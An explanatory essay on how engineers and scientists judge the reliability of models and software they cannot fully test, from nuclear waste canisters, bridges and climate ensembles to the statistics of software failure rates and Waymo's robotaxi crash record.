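Countries that bury nuclear waste have to predict whether its containers will last for thousands of years. Suppose engineers bury a test canister with iron walls 50 mm thick, and after ten years the walls have lost 0.01 mm of metal. At that rate, they would last 50,000 years. But perhaps a thin film of rust protects the iron, and after 500 years the film will break down and the metal will corrode a hundred times as fast. A model that includes this change also fits the ten-year result exactly, but it predicts that the walls will last only about 1,000 years.

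A long track record of ten-year predictions would not help the engineers choose between the two models. Climate scientists have a similar problem with predictions for the end of this century, as do bridge designers with a load the bridge has not yet carried. In each case people have to decide before they can observe the outcome, so they need other grounds for trusting or rejecting a model.

### The case against verification

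In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. The United States was then planning a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and its Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

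To verify a statement is to establish that it is true, and they argue that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside the system can affect the result. For example, someone says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and revise her paper. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her statement was sincere but incomplete, because it did not allow for everything that might happen.

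The next premise is that models of nature are never closed. A groundwater model needs values for how easily water passes through the rock everywhere, but hydrologists can measure this only in some places, and usually on a much smaller scale than the blocks of rock in the model. Drilling enough holes to fill the gaps might change the flow. The measurements also depend on assumptions, for example that the minerals have reached chemical equilibrium with the water.

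A prediction depends on all these assumptions together, so when a test fails, it is often unclear which one is wrong. A correct prediction doesn't prove that the model is true either, because different models can give the same output, as the two corrosion models do, and two errors in one model can cancel out. Drawing that conclusion is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

Hydrologists sometimes adjust a model to fit half of their data and test it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues argue that the model usually fails this test and the modellers then adjust it again, so the second half of the data becomes part of the fitting. Even a model that fits all past data may fail later, because small errors grow over time or because the system changes. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what later happened, which found that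 none of the models had predicted accurately.

"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (Oreskes et al., 1994) concludes that observations can only partially confirm a model. More numerous and varied observations strengthen the confirmation but never prove the model correct. The paper argues that models are most useful for guiding research, for example by showing which unknown quantities affect the result most.

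### Replies to the argument

The logic is sound, but it applies to every general claim about nature, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge. So it can't help a regulator tell a good model from a bad one. The five failed groundwater models are more informative, but five is a small sample. Even if such models succeeded 45% of the time, five independent ones would all fail about one time in twenty. Models in other fields have done better, as the record of past climate projections shows.

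The hydrologists de Marsily, Combes and Goblet replied to similar criticism in 1992 that they did not want certainty, only "engineering confidence". Oreskes and colleagues commend their honesty, but expect the public to react very differently to this phrase than to a claim that a model is "verified". Part of the dispute is therefore about what modellers should tell the public. Whatever they say, modellers still have to test their models. Oreskes and colleagues cite an American court case, reported in 1986, that the government lost because it had made no effort to check the reliability of a model it used to set limits on power-station emissions.

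Engineers avoid some of the dispute by defining the words differently. They use "verification" for checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and "validation" for comparing the results with reality. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that engineers can verify a program with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) observed that ecologists had called validation both essential and impossible. He proposed that a validated model is acceptable for its intended use, a definition that makes validation possible but requires someone to specify the use.

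### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed this idea furthest. She objects even to the milder claim that observations "confirm" a model, because modellers usually know from the start that some of its assumptions are false. They can instead test whether it is adequate for a stated purpose. In her account, a model is adequate if people who use it in a specified way, under specified circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose. Even an accurate model is inadequate for a forecast due tomorrow if it takes a month to run.

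Some climate models replace the ocean with a slab ocean, a shallow layer of water that stores heat but has no currents. Scientists have long used these models to estimate how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, because a shallow layer reaches its final temperature within decades, while the deep ocean takes thousands of years. The models are adequate for this estimate if changes in currents have little effect on the final temperature, but they can't predict how the currents will change.

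The best evidence that a model is adequate for a purpose is a sample of cases in which people used it for that purpose. When the outcomes come too late, evaluators rely on how the model is built, how well its parts perform, and how well the whole model does in other conditions. Parker discusses a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Scientists can test it on other materials released elsewhere, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model is adequate for the reactor.

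Joel Katzav objects that this standard is too demanding for climate models, because nobody can show that they are adequate for predicting distant changes within a stated margin. He would ask only whether their results are real possibilities. Parker replies that identifying what is possible is also a purpose, and that scientists can more easily show a model is adequate for it. The reply is fair, but knowing what is possible does not give a city the margin of error it wants when choosing the height of a sea wall.

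Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from research on microbes to raise a different problem. The people who produce a dataset are often not the people who use it, and they may be unable to judge whether it is adequate because they don't know what others will use it for.

### Estimating a model's error from an experiment

For a bridge, an evaluator can state the purpose as a number, such as the largest acceptable error in the predicted sag. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a method for estimating that error under the conditions of an experiment, V&V 20, written for simulations of fluid flow and heat. Freitas (2010), in *Effective Use of V&V20 Solution Verification Methodology*, sets out its equations. Let $S$ be the simulated value and $D$ the measured one. The comparison error is

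$$E = S - D$$

Some of this difference comes from sources other than the model's assumptions. The computer solves the equations only approximately, the engineers don't know the inputs exactly, and the instrument makes errors. Subtracting these leaves the model's own error:

$$\delta_{\text{model}} = E - \delta_{\text{num}} - \delta_{\text{input}} + \delta_D$$

Nobody knows the three errors on the right, but engineers can estimate their typical sizes. If the errors are independent, their combined size is the validation uncertainty:

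$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2}$$

Suppose a simulation predicts that a footbridge will sag 52 mm under a load of 20 tonnes, and the engineers measure 47 mm. The comparison error is 5 mm. They estimate the uncertainties as follows:

1. **Numerical.** The program divides the bridge into small blocks. With blocks twice as large, it gave 55 mm. If the error grows with the square of the block size, the coarse answer has four times the error of the fine one, so a difference of 3 mm implies errors of 4 mm and 1 mm. The engineers take 1 mm.
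2. **Input.** They vary the stiffness of the steel and the weight of the load within their likely ranges, and the simulated sag typically changes by 2 mm.
3. **Measurement.** Their instrument is typically off by 2 mm.

The validation uncertainty is $\sqrt{1 + 4 + 4} = 3$ mm. If the errors follow a bell curve, $E \pm 2u_{\text{val}}$ has about a 95% chance of containing the model's error. Here the interval is $5 \pm 6$ mm, so the model probably predicts between 1 mm too little sag and 11 mm too much. The calculation doesn't cover programming mistakes. Symons and Alvarado argue in *Can we trust Big Data?* that these are hard to find in large systems.

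The interval includes zero, but that is a poor reason to call the model accurate, because a less precise instrument would make this result more likely. An instrument with an uncertainty of 6 mm, for example, would widen the interval to about −8 to 18 mm. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the procedure estimates an error and does not pass or fail a model. The user has to decide how much error is acceptable. If the footbridge's designers can accept an error of 15 mm, the model is good enough at this load, but if they can accept only 5 mm, the experiment can't show whether it is.

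A comparison with experiment can sometimes show more clearly that a model's error is too large. *Validation methodologies for turbulent variable density flows* (2023) compares a simulated jet of fluid with a real one. For one measure of how the jet spreads, the comparison error was 0.024 and the validation uncertainty was 0.018. The model's error was therefore at least $0.024 - 0.018 = 0.006$, more than the 0.004 that the researchers had set as acceptable. This conclusion depends on their assumption of a 2% value for some of the uncertainties, which they made partly because computing resources were limited.

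### Beyond the tested load

The footbridge's designers also want to know how far it will sag under 60 tonnes. Their simulation assumes that sag is proportional to load, so it predicts 156 mm. If the simulation was off by 5 mm at 20 tonnes because the real steel is stiffer than they assumed, the error will grow to 15 mm. If it was off because friction in the supports holds the bridge up slightly, the error may stay at 5 mm. And if the steel begins to give way at 50 tonnes, the bridge could sag much further than predicted or collapse. The test at 20 tonnes is consistent with all three possibilities.

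ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) covers a model's accuracy only under the tested conditions and leaves its accuracy elsewhere to "engineering judgment". Tests at 10, 30 and 40 tonnes would show whether the error grows with the load, but would not reveal a change that begins at 50 tonnes.

Engineers can at least work out which uncertainties will also apply under the new conditions. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons research centre, calls these "traveling" uncertainties. For example, uncertainty about the steel's stiffness also affects the prediction for 60 tonnes, but the error of the instrument used at 20 tonnes doesn't.

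*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) explains when a prediction outside the tested range can be justified. Many physical models combine a very reliable theory, such as the balance of forces, with less reliable parts fitted to data, such as a formula for how far steel stretches. Oliver and colleagues require engineers to use the less reliable parts only within the range where they have been tested. For example, a laboratory can stretch small samples of a bridge's steel as hard as a 60-tonne load on the bridge would. The prediction for the whole bridge under that load is still an extrapolation, but the formula for the steel stays within its tested range.

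They also attach the uncertainty to the formula itself instead of adding it to the predicted sag. The engineers can then use the theory to calculate the resulting uncertainty in any other quantity, including one that nobody has measured. Before relying on the result, they have to check that their tests were demanding enough. For example, tests of the steel don't help much if the sag at 60 tonnes depends mainly on the joints.

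This approach needs a trustworthy theory and a list of its weak parts. Bridge engineers often have both. For the canister, the uncertain part is the corrosion rate after 500 years, and no ten-year experiment under normal conditions can measure it.

### Why a spread of models is not an error range

Climate scientists have a reliable theory of how air and water move, but they have to approximate clouds and other processes too small for their models to represent directly. Institutes approximate these processes differently, so scientists run many models, together called an ensemble, on the same emissions and compare the results. As with Federal Reserve officials' projections, the results can all be wrong in the same direction, so their spread is not a margin of error.

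Suppose the error of model $i$ has a part $b$ that all the models share and a part $d_i$ of its own:

$$e_i = b + d_i$$

The differences between models depend only on the $d_i$. If the shared part of the error is typically 0.8 degrees and the individual part 0.6, the standard deviation between models will be about 0.6 degrees, although a single model is typically wrong by $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.6^2} = 1$ degree. Averaging 36 models reduces the individual part to 0.1 degrees but does not reduce the shared part. Applying the standard-error formula to the ensemble would therefore give a margin eight times too small.

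Shared errors are common because institutes borrow computer code and ideas from each other. Models can also all omit the same process. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published ranges for sea-level rise that left out future rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, so the spread between the models could not include the effect of those changes.

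The models are also not a random sample of all reasonable models, because they come from the institutes that had the money and computers to build them. If one institute submits six versions of its model, they can pull the average towards its assumptions. Modellers may also adjust a result that looks odd next to everyone else's, which narrows the spread without necessarily reducing the error.

The IPCC claims less confidence in its warming projections than the spread of model results suggests. Its 2013 report gave the models' 5–95% range for warming by 2081–2100 under the highest emissions scenario as 2.6 to 4.8 degrees above the 1986–2005 level. Taken at face value, that range has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, which would make it "very likely" in the IPCC's terms (a probability of at least 90%). The report called it only "likely" (at least 66%). If the true probability is 66% and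 the errors follow a bell curve, a range with a 90% chance of containing the outcome would be about 1.7 times as wide, from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees. The downgrade is a judgement by experts, and no calculation shows that 66% is the right figure.

### Models that warmed too much

The IPCC had to make a larger adjustment for the next generation of models, CMIP6. *Hot models and assessed warming*, by Schmidt and Hausfather, reports that about 30% of the new models had a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) above 4.7 degrees, higher than any model in the previous generation. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the average of the new models warmed about 25% faster than the world did over the past 55 years. The new models were in some ways more realistic. They treated ice, water and clouds in more detail, according to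 a comment from *Nature* reproduced in Palm (2022), *Climate simulations*. But improving one part of a model can make its overall result worse if the old error had been cancelling another.

In its 2021 report, the IPCC stopped treating all the models' temperature projections as equally plausible. *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) lists the evidence the IPCC used instead, including ancient climates, measured surface and ocean temperatures, and studies of physical processes. The resulting "assessed" warming ranges were lower than the models' raw average would suggest.

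That helped people who needed a global temperature, but Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* notes that it left a problem for people studying local rainfall or daily extremes, because they need the full output of individual models. One remedy is to drop the models that warm too fast. Another is to study the world at a given level of warming, such as 2 degrees, whenever it occurs, because a model that reaches 2 degrees too early may still simulate the conditions at that level well. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) treats the episode as an example of adequacy for purpose, since scientists gave some models less weight for future warming but not for certain other variables.

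### Severe tests

Once scientists have used past warming to choose between models, a match with it is weak evidence for the survivors, as in a back-test. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a general account of why. In her view, passing a test supports a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. She calls such a test severe. For a claim $H$ that has passed, severity is roughly

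$$\text{severity} = P(\text{a worse fit than the one observed} \mid H \text{ is false})$$

Suppose a hydrologist adjusts a groundwater model until it matches the water level in four wells. If the model is flexible enough to match almost any four levels, a wrong model would have passed too, and the severity of the test is close to zero. Suppose she then predicts the level in a fifth well before it is drilled, and the prediction is correct to within half a metre either way. If levels in the area are spread evenly over 20 metres, a wrong model no better than guessing would pass this test about 5% of the time, so the severity is about 95%. With a margin of 5 metres either way, the wrong model could pass half the time.

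The ten-year canister test was a severe test of the claim that iron loses about 0.001 mm a year at first, but it did not test the claim that the wall will last 50,000 years, because the rival model, which includes the protective film, was also certain to pass.

Old objects offer a better test. Archaeologists in Scotland have dug up iron nails that Roman soldiers buried in a pit about 1,900 years ago. At a steady 0.001 mm a year, a nail would have lost about 2 mm of metal from its surface by now. If the film had broken down after 500 years, corrosion could have removed 140 mm of metal, enough to destroy the nail. The surviving nails are therefore evidence against the second model, provided that their iron and soil resemble the repository's. But the test is less severe than it looks, because the outer nails rusted into a crust that shielded the rest, and archaeologists can't dig up nails that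 have rusted away completely.

The severity of a test also depends on which alternatives people consider. An engineer can calculate how often a model with a failing film would pass, but not how often a model with a fault nobody has imagined would pass.

### Decisions that don't need an error estimate

People sometimes have to choose without knowing how wrong their models are. Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, is a method for finding an option that does acceptably well across many plausible models. Suppose a town is planning a sea wall, and its three models predict sea-level rises of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 metres respectively. The table gives invented figures for the total cost of construction and flood damage, in millions of euros.

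| | 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| High wall | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Low wall that the town can raise later | 20 | 45 | 75 |

The town can compare each option with the best one for the same rise in sea level. The low wall costs up to 140 million more than the best option, the high wall up to 50 million more, and the wall that can be raised later at most 15 million more. The last is therefore a reasonable choice even though nobody has put a probability on any of the models. In a real study, analysts would test the options under thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for common features in the cases where the leading option fails, and revise the plan to prevent those failures.

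Comparing options can also require less accuracy than predicting outcomes. A model that overstates flood damage by 20% for every policy still ranks the policies correctly by damage. Haasnoot and colleagues (2014) used a fast, simplified model to screen and rank water policies for the Rhine delta through the rest of the century. They couldn't test it on future floods, so they checked it against past water levels and asked experts whether changes to the dikes reduced the simulated damage by plausible amounts.

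One objection to the method is that the choice of models can decide the result, much as probabilities would. If the town removes the model with a rise of 1.5 metres, the low wall becomes the best option in every remaining case. By keeping that model, the town has judged such a rise likely enough to be worth paying to prepare for, and it would be more open to state how likely it thinks the rise is.

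Engineers more often rely on a safety margin. If a bridge has to carry 60 tonnes, they may design it so that the predicted collapse load is 120 tonnes. It will then carry its load as long as the real collapse load is at least half the predicted one, whatever the cause of the error. Aircraft can't carry so much extra weight, so their structures generally have to withstand only 1.5 times the largest load expected in service.

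The size of a margin usually comes from experience with similar structures, so it includes a rough estimate of error, which may not apply to a new kind of structure. A margin also protects only against the kinds of failure that the engineers calculated. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State treated wind as a steady sideways force and left twisting out of their calculations. The bridge was strong enough to resist that steady force in winds far above 40 miles an hour, but in November 1940, four months after it opened, a wind of about that speed set the deck twisting until it broke apart.

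## Can a complex software system be tested enough to bound its failure rate?

An engineer who has seen a beam hold 60 tonnes can assume that it will also hold 59, but a program may handle the inputs 59 and 61 correctly and fail on 60. The reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software fails on particular combinations of events, not because some load has become too great. Software engineers therefore can't rely on a safety margin as bridge designers do, and depend heavily on test runs.

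### Counting the paths through a program

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that nobody can, in general, describe the errors of a program longer than about 300 lines. Their argument has four steps:

1. Where no software is involved, scientists can describe errors statistically. They draw a random sample, often of about 100 cases, and generalize from it.
2. Programs are full of conditional instructions, such as "if the mass is less than 10 units, go to line 100". Statistics describes errors with random variables, which Symons and Horner say cannot contain such conditions.
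3. Without statistics, the only general way to describe a program's errors is to test every path, meaning every route that a run can take through the instructions.
4. Programs have too many paths to test.

The fourth step is a matter of counting. A two-way branch doubles the number of paths, so a program of $M$ lines with a branch every $N$ lines has $2^{M/N}$ of them. For 1,000 lines with a branch every ten, that is

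$$2^{1000/10} = 2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

Testing every path through the 1,000-line program would take trillions of times the age of the universe at one path per second. *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Symons and Horner, 2019) calculates that it would still take about 10,000 times the age of the universe if each test lasted only as long as light takes to travel a metre. Some paths can never occur because one condition rules out another, but realistic programs are also far longer than 1,000 lines.

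The second step is wrong because a random variable is any number that depends on a random outcome, and the rule connecting the two can contain any number of conditions. For example, whether a randomly chosen patient reacts badly to a drug depends on age, genes, other illnesses and other medicines, yet researchers can estimate the share of such patients without tracing every combination. Symons and Horner also calculate that the necessary sample grows exponentially with the number of paths, but that calculation is for checking whether the errors follow a bell curve across all the paths. A user who wants to know what share of runs will fail needs only one number.

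In *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, the philosopher Nicola Angius (2014) accepts their main argument but denies that it makes software a special case. He compares untested paths with the problem of induction, since physicists have not observed every instance of their laws either. He is right that incomplete testing is normal in science, but an engineer can't use the comparison to work out how much confidence 3,000 successful runs justify.

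### Random inputs

An engineer can measure that confidence by treating the inputs as random, even though the program is deterministic. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, made this point to engineers who thought probability had no place in software. A program that fails on an input will fail again whenever the same circumstances recur. But nobody knows when those circumstances will recur, so failures in use are random, and testers can estimate their rate.

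To estimate a system's failure rate, testers need its operational profile, the probabilities with which different inputs arrive in actual use. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) defines statistical testing as testing in which a random process produces test cases with those same probabilities.

Suppose a bank tests the software of its cash machines on 3,000 transactions drawn at random from actual use, and none fails. By the rule of three, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This bound does not depend on the number of paths through the software. The tests covered at most 3,000 of the $10^{30}$ paths, but if the faulty paths together made up more than 0.1% of use, the sample would probably have included one.

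A program can contain many faults and still rarely fail. Strigini and Littlewood cite a study of large systems in which about 30% of the faults would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Testers who try strange inputs may find dozens of such faults, but removing them hardly changes the failure rate. Random tests tend to first find the faults that cause the most failures.

Symons and Horner answered this kind of argument in 2019. They object that what they call "soak testing" (running a program for a long time and recording its errors) covers only a tiny share of the program's paths, and that the results describe the observed behaviour and not the program itself. Both objections are correct if the aim is to locate the faults. In an earlier reply to Angius and another critic, Symons and Horner define their goal as stating all the necessary and sufficient conditions that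 describe the error distribution. No sample can supply those conditions, but the bank doesn't need them to bound how often its machines fail.

### When the inputs change

Symons and Horner also write that testers may be able to certify software for conditions identical to those of the tests. Littlewood's answer does not remove this limit, because the bound of 0.1% applies to one operational profile.

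Suppose 0.1% of the bank's transactions involve foreign cards. If the software failed on every foreign card, its overall failure rate would be 0.1%, which equals the bound, so 3,000 tests without a failure only just count against that possibility. If the bank then installs the machines at an airport where 10% of transactions involve foreign cards, the same tests are consistent with a failure rate near 10% there. Another 3,000 tests without a failure, all on foreign cards, would bound the failure rate on those cards near 0.1%, but the bank would first have to recognize that foreign cards might cause failures.

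Some operational profiles are easier to know than others. Strigini and Littlewood write that engineers can often simulate an aircraft or an industrial plant accurately, because they understand the physical system well. The profile of business software is harder to know, because people find uses for a new product that its designers didn't foresee. A program's reliability can also differ greatly between users, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method in 1993 for converting a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

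Testers also need a way to decide whether each run was correct, which engineers call an oracle. Cheap computing has made very large numbers of simulated tests possible since the 1990s, so doubts about the simulator and the oracle have become more important than the number of tests, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011) in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. If an oracle overlooks half of all failures, 3,000 runs with no detected failures bound the failure rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If it always overlooks one kind of failure, the runs provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs.

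### Failures too rare to test for

A failure rate of 0.1% would be far too high for an aircraft's flight controls. The usual target for the most critical aircraft equipment is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

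By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below $10^{-9}$ per hour takes $3/10^{-9}$, or 3 billion, hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or 10,000 computers running at once about 34 years. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

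Their conclusion is about software that responds many times a second, such as flight controls, but a reactor's emergency shutdown system may have to act only once in several years. If simulating an emergency takes a second, testers can run 30,000 simulations in a day. If the system passed all of them, that would bound its chance of failure per emergency at 0.01%.

Littlewood and Strigini put the difficulty in another way, by asking how long a system that has not yet failed is likely to continue without failing. Let $\lambda$ be the unknown failure rate per hour, and suppose the system has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. The chance of this is $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. If an observer starts from ignorance, treating all values of $\lambda$ as equally plausible, Bayes' theorem gives the distribution of $\lambda$ after the test:

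$$p(\lambda \mid \text{no failure in } t_0) = t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}$$

The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, averaged over this distribution:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure.

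Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, since engineers always know something about a system before they test it. But that knowledge has to be very strong to make much difference. In one of their examples, an engineer tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the engineer must have given it a 46% chance before the test. The test raises that to 50%, so the engineer already had nearly all of that confidence beforehand.

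Long service can eventually provide the evidence. Littlewood estimates that the critical computers of the Airbus A320 and similar aircraft have demonstrated a failure rate of about $10^{-8}$ per hour over hundreds of millions of hours. No one could have shown this before the aircraft began carrying passengers. He recalls a regulator saying that it might be best not to fly on a new type of aircraft until it has completed a few million hours without a failure.

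### Repairs and spare versions

Testers usually repair the faults they find, so a program's past failures understate its current reliability. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the times between failures and use it to estimate the failure rate after the latest repair. They work well for modest reliability targets, but further testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Testers find the faults that cause the most frequent failures early, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less.

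Butler and Finelli extended such a curve for six experimental programs until it reached the reliability that aircraft need. For the first program, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data and that no repair introduces a new fault.

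Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about $3 \times (10^{-6})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$ of inputs. Testers could then establish a very low failure rate for the whole system by measuring the much higher failure rate of each version.

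The failures are not independent, however. Butler and Finelli report that John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails independently on a tenth of those and on nothing else, so it fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$ of inputs, or one in 10,000.

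Extra versions still improve reliability, but by less than they would if they failed independently. To measure the improvement, testers have to find out how often versions fail together, and in a very reliable system these joint failures are as rare as the system failures they are trying to rule out. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and an engineer who then assumed independence would estimate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

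### Driverless cars

Road deaths are rare enough to cause the same difficulty. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This is the rule of three applied to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

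Fleets have since grown much larger. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But the rule of three applies only to a record without deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was struck by another vehicle. If fatal crashes count regardless of who caused them, one in 271 million miles gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.7 per 100 million miles, and any others would raise it. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4, so deaths alone can't yet show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

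Less severe crashes provide much more data. According to Auto.cz, Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure implies about three such crashes, compared with the 58 the company would expect from human drivers. Chance could easily produce that result if the true reduction were 85% or 99%, but not if there were no reduction.

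Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the researchers' rates for all police-reportable crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported. They kept only 22% of the 736 incidents they reviewed from all companies, so the size of the reduction depends partly on their judgement.

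The reduction also differs by type of crash. IIHS found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a study of 56.7 million Waymo miles in which Kusano and colleagues divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's own figures, crashes that injured a pedestrian fell by 93%, and those that injured a motorcyclist by 82%.

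Human drivers can be drunk, tired or distracted, so part of Waymo's advantage over them may come from avoiding their worst driving. An average driver in an average car is also easier to beat than a driver in a new car with automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than those of all drivers and 90% lower than those of people driving the newest cars.

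### New cities and new software

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers where they have driven most is strong. It is weaker for the next city. The IIHS results by city, reported by ConsumerAffairs, were:

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

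IIHS cautions that the Austin sample was small. The whole study included only 64 driverless Waymo crashes, so chance may explain much of the variation. Results from four cities are also too few to give a narrow prediction interval for a fifth. Waymo's own comparison leaves out motorways, and its cities have almost no snow, so neither study can show how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

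Crash records can also miss a problem that the company has found by other means. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. *Data* notes that no Waymo car in Phoenix had been in a crash related to motorway construction.

A software update raises the same question as a new city, because the record since 2019 combines the results of every version in that period. A company would take longer to detect an increase in more severe crashes, because they are rarer. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the change would need enough miles for the old version to have had nine or ten such crashes. At Waymo's reported rate, that is about 14 million miles. The fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so the test would take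 less than four weeks. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the same test would need about 850 million miles, or more than four years. The company would have updated the software again long before then.

### Combining tests with other evidence

Tests alone can't establish very low failure rates, so engineers add other evidence, such as how carefully a team wrote the program or a mathematical proof that part of it meets its specification. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice of this kind is mainly evidence that a program has no faults, not that its failure rate is below a particular number. Conservative Bayesian inference, which they and colleagues at City University in London helped to develop, combines test results with confidence that the program has no faults.

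Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program will never fail, and has no further opinion about how often it fails if it does. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would require a probability for every possible failure rate. The conservative method instead tries every way of distributing the remaining 10% and keeps the worst result. If $\theta$ is the initial confidence and $n$ the number of runs without a failure, then

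$$P(\text{next run fails}) \le \max_q \frac{(1-\theta)\,q\,(1-q)^n}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^n}$$

The worst case is a failure rate $q$ of about $1/n$. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the tests, and a much lower one would make the next run less likely to fail. With $\theta = 90\%$ and 3,000 failure-free runs, the chance that the next run fails is at most about 1 in 76,000. An assessor who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put that chance at 1 in 3,002.

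Most of that improvement comes from the assessor's 90% confidence that the program has no faults, and this dependence is the method's main weakness. If only 50% confidence was justified, the bound is seven times higher. To justify 90% from experience, a company could point to earlier programs it developed the same way. Starting from ignorance, $s$ successes in $s$ attempts give a probability of $(s+1)/(s+2)$ that the next attempt will succeed, so the company would need eight earlier programs, all without faults. Littlewood and Strigini complain that engineers don't even collect figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

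Nobody could reasonably believe that a driverless car will never crash, so an assessor would have to start from a belief that its crash rate is below some small figure. The guaranteed bound can't fall below that figure however far the car drives. The method takes the worst case only where the assessor has stated no belief. It still assumes that the tests match actual use and that the oracle catches every failure.

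A safety case can include those assumptions. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It divides the main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For a robotaxi service, the smaller claims might be that the cars crash less than human drivers in Phoenix, that they recognize when they have left the area they know, and that they can stop safely if a sensor fails. A reviewer can then see that the crash record supports only the first claim, and only for Phoenix.

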